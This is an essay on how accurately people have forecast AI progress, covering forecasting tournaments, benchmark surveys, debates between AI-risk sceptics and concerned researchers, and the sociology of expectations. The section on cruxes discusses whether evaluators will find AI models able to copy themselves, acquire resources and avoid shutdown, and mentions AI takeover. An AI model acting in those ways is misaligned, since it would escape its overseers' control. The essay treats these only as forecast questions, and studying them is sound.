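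Scoring people only on advances that happened also favours whoever gave the highest probabilities. Someone who had given every AI milestone a 100% chance would have a perfect score in the table. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions.

The climate questions suggest why the experts did not do better overall. Experts expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air a year by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity to fall to $3.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI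 and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology.

Individual forecasters in both groups clearly beat educated members of the public. But they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. Those rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The no-change rule would have done badly on the AI benchmark questions.

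### What 421 people expected of 2025

Forecasters who follow AI closely were more accurate over a shorter period. Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people to predict how far AI would have advanced by the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results with the survey's organisers, half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% expected it by 2040.

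Five questions were about benchmarks. RE-Bench tests open-ended machine-learning research, on a scale where 1 is a human expert's reference score. SWE-Bench Verified uses real programming problems, Cybench uses tasks from hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result.

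| Question | Level when forecast | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
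| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73% |

The median forecast was close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and somewhat too high on SWE-Bench. (The OSWorld result rose from 66.3% after Epoch AI's first analysis, so the last column of the OSWorld row may refer to the earlier figure.) On average across the seven questions, the forecasters' ranges contained the result 77% of the time, so they were only slightly overconfident.

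Luck partly explains why the FrontierMath forecast looks so accurate. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the reported record on the benchmark jumped from 2% to about 25%. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) tracks how the announcement affected the answers. By Epoch AI's account, the median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, so the two groups' errors largely cancelled.

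Some respondents expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on Cybench, because high scores could suggest that their models were dangerous. Others thought the tasks were too hard, and they did not extend the existing trend. Respondents had good reasons to expect a high score on SWE-Bench, since companies were competing on it, and Epoch AI was puzzled that the result was not closer to 90%.

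The largest error was on revenue. The survey's starting figure was out of date, since the three companies' revenue was already about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion, while actual revenue rose almost fivefold. The forecasters underestimated how much customers would pay for AI even though they were unusually enthusiastic followers of it. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

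Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average, 0.26, is about what someone would get by answering 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but the contrast with the benchmark forecasts fits Epoch AI's view that forecasters do better when they have good past data to extrapolate from.

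### Forecasts that 2026 overtook

Most forecasts that came due after 2025, or that events proved wrong before then, predicted slower progress than occurred. Todd compared forecasts from several groups over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. Todd, who had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, also scored his own forecasts.

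| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
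| OpenAI's and Anthropic's annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, so many other forecasts were further off. He says he erred partly because AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he set his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one. He says he also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as tiny, although it can represent as much progress as a later rise from 10% to 20%.

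The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, and their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. (In 2000 a foundation offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems.) OpenAI released its solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Two months later Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis.

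The event happened within two years, when researchers had expected it to take about 30. An event can happen before its median date without anyone having made a mistake. But a forecaster who gave this one a 50% chance by 2054, and assumed the chance was the same every year, would have given it only about a 4.5% chance of happening in the first two years. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

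LEAP's experts were less far off. In 2025 they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is much stricter, since it requires AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. In June 2026 its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035. Alpöge's guidance may disqualify the Riemann proof under those rules, so two people who foresaw the same events could have given very different dates for the two questions.

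The collection of solved problems that OpenAI published in October also startled mathematicians. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) gathered their first responses. Tim Santens had thought one of the results "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the solutions to two very different problems used one of his favourite techniques and cited his work. Such recollections are weaker evidence than dated forecasts, but they suggest that the AI researchers of 2024 did not misjudge mathematics simply because they understood it less well than mathematicians did.

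In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few to predict the breakthrough. Marcus called that prediction "pure fantasy", although he had expected verifiable methods to help mathematics most.

### What Todd's comparison leaves out

Todd's scored forecasts are mostly about benchmarks, mathematics and revenue, where AI has improved fastest. They give little information about robots, scientific experiments or how reliably AI does ordinary office work. METR's 2025 trial with programmers would have been evidence for the opposite conclusion, because both groups of outside experts had expected too much of AI.

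Timing also biases the comparison. The record score on a fixed benchmark can only rise, so a forecast for December 2026 can be proved too low by September but can't be proved too high until December. A review before the deadline will therefore find the pessimists' errors first. Old predictions of AGI have the opposite bias, because only those that put it too early could have been proved wrong so far. Todd allows for this in one case, noting that his own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out to be too high.

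His favourable view of company leaders needs the most caution. He suggests that what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, judges some of the most prominent claims more harshly. Of the five predictions it had settled by September 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal had come true. The four that failed were a claim by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, one by OpenAI's Sam Altman about AI agents joining the workforce that year, one by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction about radiologists.

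The website picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than most, so its 20% success rate is no more representative than Todd's selection. Musk's claim was also far broader than a forecast of a benchmark score. Leaders who are nearly right about the next model can still be much too early in predicting what it will be able to replace.

### Whether people with short timelines forecast worse

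If the belief that AGI is near came mainly from excitement, people who hold it should make worse forecasts about AI in general. The AI Digest survey allows a direct test, because it asked the same people when they expected HLMI and also asked them for predictions whose outcomes were soon known.

Epoch AI divided the respondents into those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later. The first group gave higher benchmark forecasts, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Their average scores were −0.014 and +0.059, respectively. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the groups did not differ, a gap at least this large would occur by chance 39% of the time (p = 0.39).

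This is evidence against a large difference in either direction, but the test was narrow. Nearly everyone in the survey expected HLMI by 2040, so others would call most of the "later" group optimists. The survey cannot show how accurate someone who expects AGI in 2100 would have been. It also covered only one year, in which the median benchmark forecasts were fairly accurate and neither group had much chance to outperform the other.

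Comparing surveys suggests that people with short timelines have recently forecast capabilities more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents predicted 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Todd had seen more evidence when he made his forecast in August, but he still expected only 32% by the end of 2026. The LEAP experts, whose timelines are longer, were further off on programming. In late 2025, their median forecast for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

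That last result is imprecise. A reader pointed out below the article that the test had 15 problems, so 33% meant five correct answers. A model with that score could have a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 60%. The reader added that earlier models had solved three of the 15 between them, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

Even the forecasters who expect advanced AI soonest have sometimes underestimated progress. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up research as much as METR's figures now implied. Events have mostly moved more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, at 70–90% of its pace by Todd's account. But the scenario predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was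 earning about $65 billion.

Groups also change their outlook. The superforecasters of 2022 were the most doubtful about AI. In 2026, the superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave a slightly earlier date for AGI than the experts did, and expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. A group's past errors therefore do not show which way its present forecasts are wrong.

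### From benchmark scores to AGI and the economy

Someone who forecasts benchmark scores well may still be wrong about when AGI will arrive, because that forecast also depends on how much of the ability AGI requires is measured by the benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters who disagree about this. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, expected AGI around 2031, while Ege Erdil, co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Erdil can accept that scores will rise quickly but deny that this brings AGI much closer. RE-Bench, for instance, consists of well-defined problems with quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves very large codebases and many tasks at once.

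The 2022 tournament also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100. This finding concerns risk rather than AGI dates, but the difficulty is similar. A better test will come in 2030, when the tournament settles a question on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

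Forecasts of AI's economic effects have a mixed record. Most people underestimated the companies' revenue, but Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026. These results are compatible because even $100 billion in revenue is small beside the world economy. Customers may also misjudge the tools' benefits, as METR's programmers did, or be paying for benefits that will take years to appear in national statistics.

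To turn a benchmark trend into a date, forecasters must choose a target score. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) does this for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Daniel Kokotajlo had assumed that such a system must reliably complete tasks that take a person three years, but he lowered this to one year after trying Claude Opus 4.6. He estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months. At that rate, the lower target alone brings the date forward by about six months, because a threefold increase takes about 1.6 doublings.

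Under steady doubling, even raising the threshold a hundredfold would add only a little over two years. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether *any* finite length of task would be enough. If the benchmark leaves out something that software engineers need, AI could pass every threshold on it without being able to replace them. The forecasts scored so far cannot settle this, because they predicted how fast scores would rise, not what a high score would make possible.

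## Whether debate and new results change minds

Forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about what the scores will mean, so they may need to debate it. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and superforecasters had four months to debate, with incentives to share their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, compared with 0.38% for the median superforecaster.

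Some critics thought the two sides had not talked enough, or that nobody in the tournament could present the case for AI risk well. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested these explanations with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

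*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put it above 10%.

For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each sceptic also had a video call with a concerned participant, in which they summarised each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

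| Estimated chance of catastrophe | Sceptics, start | Sceptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose while their mean fell, so the group did not clearly move either way. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the sceptics' arguments seem to have had little influence on this. Three of the six said that, after the release of GPT-4 that March, governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than the three had expected. One cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, one now thought an AI takeover without a catastrophe was more likely, and one gave no reason.

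Both sides expected very capable AI. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Because the dispute was about AI's danger, the project is only indirect evidence of how a debate about the arrival of AGI would go.

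### What a crux is worth

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's mind about a larger disagreement. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have answers by 2030. The participants made quick forecasts on 33 of them.

A valuable crux has an uncertain answer that would make a real difference. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 20% chance, and thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If it does, they will raise their estimate to 28%, and if it doesn't, they will lower it to 15.7%. The size of the change they should expect is:

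0.35 × 8 points + 0.65 × 4.3 points = 5.6 points

Rosenberg and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this measure, because a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% can mean more than a rise from 15% to 18%. By that version, the answer would give this person about 2% of the information they would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. Answers to the concerned group's best cruxes for 2030 would give its median member about the same share.

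A second measure is how far a crux would bring two people together. The best crux by this measure was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The table shows how the answer would affect two participants, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael. Of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, they ranked in the middle for how much closer the crux would bring them.

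| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. The researchers combined these into 22.2%, so the expected gap afterwards is:

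0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

The gap would shrink by only about one point. Rosenberg and colleagues report a 5.35% reduction, though these rounded figures give slightly less than 5%. Nearly all of the change would come from Yael, and a positive finding would widen the gap.

Part of the reason is that a consistent forecaster's possible later estimates average out to the present one, as with Alice and the death penalty studies. Two people can therefore expect a crux to narrow the gap between them only if they disagree about how likely it is. If Blake had also given the crux a 31.5% chance, the expected gap would have stayed at 22.7 points.

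Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 40%. In an ideal case, they would disagree only about whether AI will transform economic growth by 2030. Both would put the chance of catastrophe at 90% if it does and at less than 1% if it doesn't, but the first gives such growth a 1% chance and the second gives it 44%. In 2030 they would almost agree about catastrophe, whichever of them had been right about growth.

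The participants found no question like that. Some much-discussed developments, such as American economic growth averaging 4% a year, made no difference to the median member of either group. AI solving new mathematical problems made little difference. The sceptics thought this more likely than the concerned group did (20% against 10%), but the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it did not.

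### Why the groups still disagreed

The project weakens the idea that the two sides had simply failed to engage with each other's arguments. In a final survey, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists largely matched what the other side had written. However, three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the sceptics, and some people still felt misunderstood. Only the sceptics had a special reading list, and most of them also attended question sessions with experts on AI risk. The project was therefore a better test of whether sceptics had missed the case for concern than of whether concerned people had missed the case against it.

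No single crux was likely to close much of the gap, which also suggests that the groups did not disagree mainly about the years before 2030. But participants considered each crux separately, and several surprises together might move them more. People are also unreliable judges of what would change their minds. Concerned participants had often expected particular AI policies to make little difference to their estimates, yet some lowered those estimates when policymakers started paying attention. They also considered how likely catastrophe would be if AI killed growing numbers of people in two separate events. Their median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour.

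The explanation that the two groups hold different worldviews fits the evidence better. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and argued that humanity would die out only if many things went wrong. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for others, so they argued that human survival would depend on many things going right.

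The groups also trusted different people. If leading researchers on AI alignment (making AI do what people intend) halved their own estimates of the risk, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, while the median sceptic's would not change. Still, the evidence about worldviews comes mostly from participants' comments, and it does not show how they came to hold such different views.

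The Forecasting Research Institute leaves open the possibility that motivated reasoning might be part of the answer. Safety researchers could be motivated by their careers, and superforecasters by their reputations. But the project did not measure what participants wanted to be true, so it provides no evidence for or against this explanation.

Continued disagreement also does not prove that anyone was irrational. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed that perfectly rational people who start with the same priors cannot keep disagreeing once their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge. However, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic, and these participants had very different priors.

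Discussion does change minds in some other settings. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot substantially and lastingly reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by answering each person's reasons with evidence. The chatbot could cite facts because conspiracy theories usually concern past events, but nobody has comparable facts about 2100.

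Opponents in a scientific dispute can collect new data together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scholars who had done this whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did. The participants in the AI project mostly exchanged arguments and will have to wait until 2030 for most of the data.

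### What nine months of news did

Members of the LEAP panel estimated in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, how important AI would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is the technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture.

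| Average expected level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their views the most, and the gap between them and the experts shrank by about half. The outcome that superforecasters most often chose as the likeliest went from a technology of the decade in 2025 to the technology of the century by 2026.

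The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. They could include people who responded to the news, since a superforecaster who moved by that group's average of 0.39 points would be among them. Another 15% raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point. Since there were so many large changes in both directions, some of them probably came from people answering a rather vague question differently on another day. The averages are more informative, but they don't show which events changed people's answers or whether discussion with others contributed.

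### People who changed their minds in public

Some people have explained why they changed their minds. On 14 January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. She gave a 20% chance that AI would reach the same success rate on tasks longer than about 40 hours. By 5 March, she had raised her guess for the task length to more than 100 hours.

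Her main reason was the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. When she made her forecast, the best model could do about half of the tasks that take a person five hours. By February, the new model could do about half of those that take roughly 12 hours. She did not take that number literally, but the model had solved 14 of the test's 19 longest tasks at least some of the time. AI agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler, which translates code into a form a computer can run.

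The *AI 2027* forecasters changed their estimates more. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected advanced AI sooner than his co-authors did, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029 at 50%. By November Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues had all moved their estimates to 2027, mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic.

METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on a combined index of tests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8 and reports that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speedup. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which matches the AI-driven pace of 1.7 times normal that Lifland and colleagues used.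 If progress were only 1.5 times as fast and AI were responsible for half of the increase, the AI-driven pace would be 1.25 times normal.

Lifland and colleagues were right to change their forecast, because such a pace had looked very unlikely even under their most aggressive model. How much they should have changed it depends on how much they trust METR's figures. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but these are not fully independent checks. One relied on workers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up, which the forecasters admit may be too high.

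Karthik Tadepalli moved the other way. He had written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) he wrote that he had become "less and less comfortable" with the position he had endorsed. His main reason was that METR had studied how much AI was speeding up AI research, and its report had no evidence about the next step, from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats experts at everything. People with long timelines usually doubt that step, because progress in other fields may depend on data that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thought that more computing power for experiments probably explained some of the acceleration.

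This reversal was smaller than Kokotajlo's. Tadepalli found such a bottleneck "generally plausible" but had not thought about it enough to take a firm position. Mowshowitz also worried that some people were overreacting, and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he thought that many of the people now changing their dates were "fixing their failure to update previously", since the AI companies had already described how fast they were progressing.

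People who announce a change of mind are probably not typical, because someone whose estimate has barely moved has less reason to write about it. These cases therefore show what can persuade people, but not how often it does.

### Telling a strong prior from a biased reading

Measuring changes in percentage points makes people with extreme estimates look more stubborn than they are. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, a change of 0.02 points, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%, a change of five points. Bayes' theorem measures a change by the factor that multiplies or divides the odds, and by that measure the two changes were similar in size. The sceptic's odds were multiplied by 1.2, and the concerned participant's were divided by 1.33, from 1:3 to 1:4.

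Blake and Yael's forecasts also imply that if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, Yael's odds of catastrophe would rise by a factor of about 1.5 and Blake's by about 1.1. If Blake applied Yael's factor instead, Blake's estimate would go from 0.20% to 0.30%, still about 30 percentage points below Yael's. Almost all of the gap therefore comes from their different priors.

Blake's lower ratio is not a clear sign of bias either. Another sceptic argued that AI might have the three abilities only weakly, and that discovering them would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Blake would also be only slightly reassured if evaluators did *not* find the abilities, and so treats either result as weak evidence. The median sceptic expected to react much more strongly, with a tenfold increase from 0.1% to 1%. If evaluators do find the abilities and these sceptics stay at 0.1%, they will need to justify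 this with a reason they would have accepted beforehand.

A strong prior can still be unreasonable. The sceptics' lowest initial estimate was 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. Someone who starts there would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about ten million to reach 1%, so they could weigh every new result fairly and still barely move. Critics therefore have to ask what justified such confidence at the start, and no forecaster has a record on comparable questions that could justify it.

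Whether someone should change their forecast also depends on what they expected. LEAP panellists who had expected the rapid progress of 2025 had little reason to change their answers, unlike those who had expected slow progress. The 74% who stayed within a point probably include both groups. Cotra called her March article "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)". Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction should change their method as well as their latest number, or they will probably have to make the same correction again.

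## How groups, money and media sustain a shared expectation

Most people who forecast a date for AGI have colleagues, employers, readers or funders with their own expectations. These expectations can affect the technology as well as the forecast.

### How a promise becomes a requirement

*The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a field that studies the effects of predictions before anyone can check them. According to *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003), expectations matter most for products that are not yet on sale, because investors have to keep paying before anyone can show that these products are useful.

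When researchers promise a new ability, the promise attracts money and people. Funders then expect results, so researchers have to work toward what they promised. Competitors who doubt the promise may join in too, because they would lose badly if it came true without them. With enough money and effort, the technology may arrive partly because people predicted it. Moore's law is a standard example. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. Chipmakers came to plan their products around the next doubling, which helped keep the trend going.

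There is some evidence in AI that promises attract funding and can become requirements. The 1954 translation demonstration helped to attract funding for Georgetown's researchers. A promise became a requirement in a leaked agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* reports that, under the agreement, a system counted as AGI if it could generate $100 billion in profit.

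In the last step, the expectation helps to fulfil itself, mainly by funding computing power. AI companies improve their models by buying more of it, and most of their better algorithms also come from experiments that need it, according to a commenter on *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write. The commenter expected both kinds of progress to slow around 2030 if transformative AI had not arrived by then. If this is right, investors who expect AGI are paying for some of the progress that seems to confirm their expectation, and a loss of confidence would slow progress even if the methods were sound.

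But money cannot make an unsuitable method work. Georgetown's researchers had funding and still abandoned the codes from the demonstration. The Expectations Network's *About the network* observes that early hype often vastly exceeds what a technology achieves. It is also hard to measure how much an expectation contributed to a success, because that requires a comparison with a similar technology that people expected less of. The leading AI companies don't provide that comparison, because they all work under much the same expectation.

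### Who is most certain

In a 1990 study of nuclear missile guidance, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that the people most certain of the figures for missiles' accuracy were those who were committed to the missiles but had not produced the figures themselves. The people who produced the figures were less certain because they knew how much judgement had gone into them. Outsiders who distrusted the programme were also less certain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed group sits in a dip in the middle, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

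If the same pattern holds for AI, investors, managers and enthusiastic users should be more certain about AGI than the researchers who build and test the models. The survey in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) is consistent with the part about researchers. About 71% of the researchers who responded did not consider current systems such as ChatGPT intelligent, and about 60% doubted that future systems based on similar technology would be. Respondents who gave their field as AI or computational linguistics were the most sceptical.

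An Anthropic survey provides evidence to the contrary. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the company's staff with American adults.

| Answer | Americans | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI cuts a task to a quarter of the time or less | 26% of adults who use AI at work | 59% |
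| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |

The people closest to the technology were much more optimistic than the public. They may know more, since they see models before release. But people who expect rapid progress are more likely to apply to an AI company, and AI may suit the work done there better than most other work. The second row also relies on workers' own estimates of time saved, which programmers in a 2025 METR study got badly wrong.

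Neither survey really tests the certainty trough, because the trough concerns how sure each person is. If every member of Anthropic's staff thought a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 was only 55% likely, all of them could still say they expected it. Anthropic also employs people who do no research, and the trough predicts that they would be surer than the researchers. AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes closer to measuring certainty, because its median answers put 45 years between a 10% and a 90% chance of machines doing every task. MacKenzie would expect such a wide range from people who produce the results, but without answers to the same question from investors and managers, the trough is only a plausible guess about AI.

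Experts' optimism about AI also varies by subject. Pew Research Center found that 69% of AI experts expected AI to benefit the economy, compared with 21% of the American public. But only 11% of the experts, and 9% of the public, expected it to have a positive effect on elections.

### The flood that did not come

Critics who compare belief in AGI to a religion sometimes add that believers will only become more fervent if AGI fails to arrive by a predicted date. This idea draws heavily on *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that beings on other planets had sent her messages saying that a great flood would strike North America on 21 December 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and their paid observers joined her group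 by pretending to believe.

No saucer came, and early on 21 December Martin announced a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had spared the world. According to the book, people who had avoided publicity then called the newspapers and eagerly sought converts. Festinger used the case as a prominent example of his theory of cognitive dissonance, according to which people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash and try to reduce it. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can reduce the discomfort by explaining the failure away and by winning converts, whose agreement is reassuring.

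Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used newly unsealed files from Festinger's papers to argue that the main claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. The group had been recruiting for months before the predicted flood. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, sent letters about the prophecy, and a magazine printed one in September 1954. The researchers' own notes from before the flood date describe "real proselytizing" of five teenage boys.

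The book also interpreted similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the book treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when expected, Martin lectured an air force sergeant for more than an hour and a half, and the book presented this as an example of the group's new zeal.

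The researchers had also influenced the group they were studying. Martin's followers called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as spiritually important. When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with doubts he claimed to have. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and "can't afford to doubt". Riecken went back inside and declared that his faith had returned. Martin brightened, according to Festinger's notes, and wrote the message about the world being spared. Riecken had helped to produce the behaviour that seemed to confirm a theory, as von Osten had unwittingly done with his horse, but Riecken knew that he was deceiving people.

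Kelly's case is strongest on the earlier recruiting and the researchers' interference, because much of the evidence comes from the researchers' own notes. It is less conclusive about what people believed afterwards. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. They were retreating from the prophecy, as Kelly argues, but they were also reinterpreting it so that it had not quite failed, much as Festinger's theory predicts. Martin had also offered one explanation before Riecken stepped in, so she might have found another without him.

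Even so, there is little evidence that a failed prediction makes believers more fervent, though their general outlook can survive it. Kelly accepts that members kept up their belief for a few days. The group then broke up, and although Martin and the Laugheads went on believing in messages from space, Kelly found no sign that they tried to spread the failed prophecy. Other studies found that a Pentecostal group did not start recruiting when the disaster it expected failed to happen, and that failed predictions reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses.

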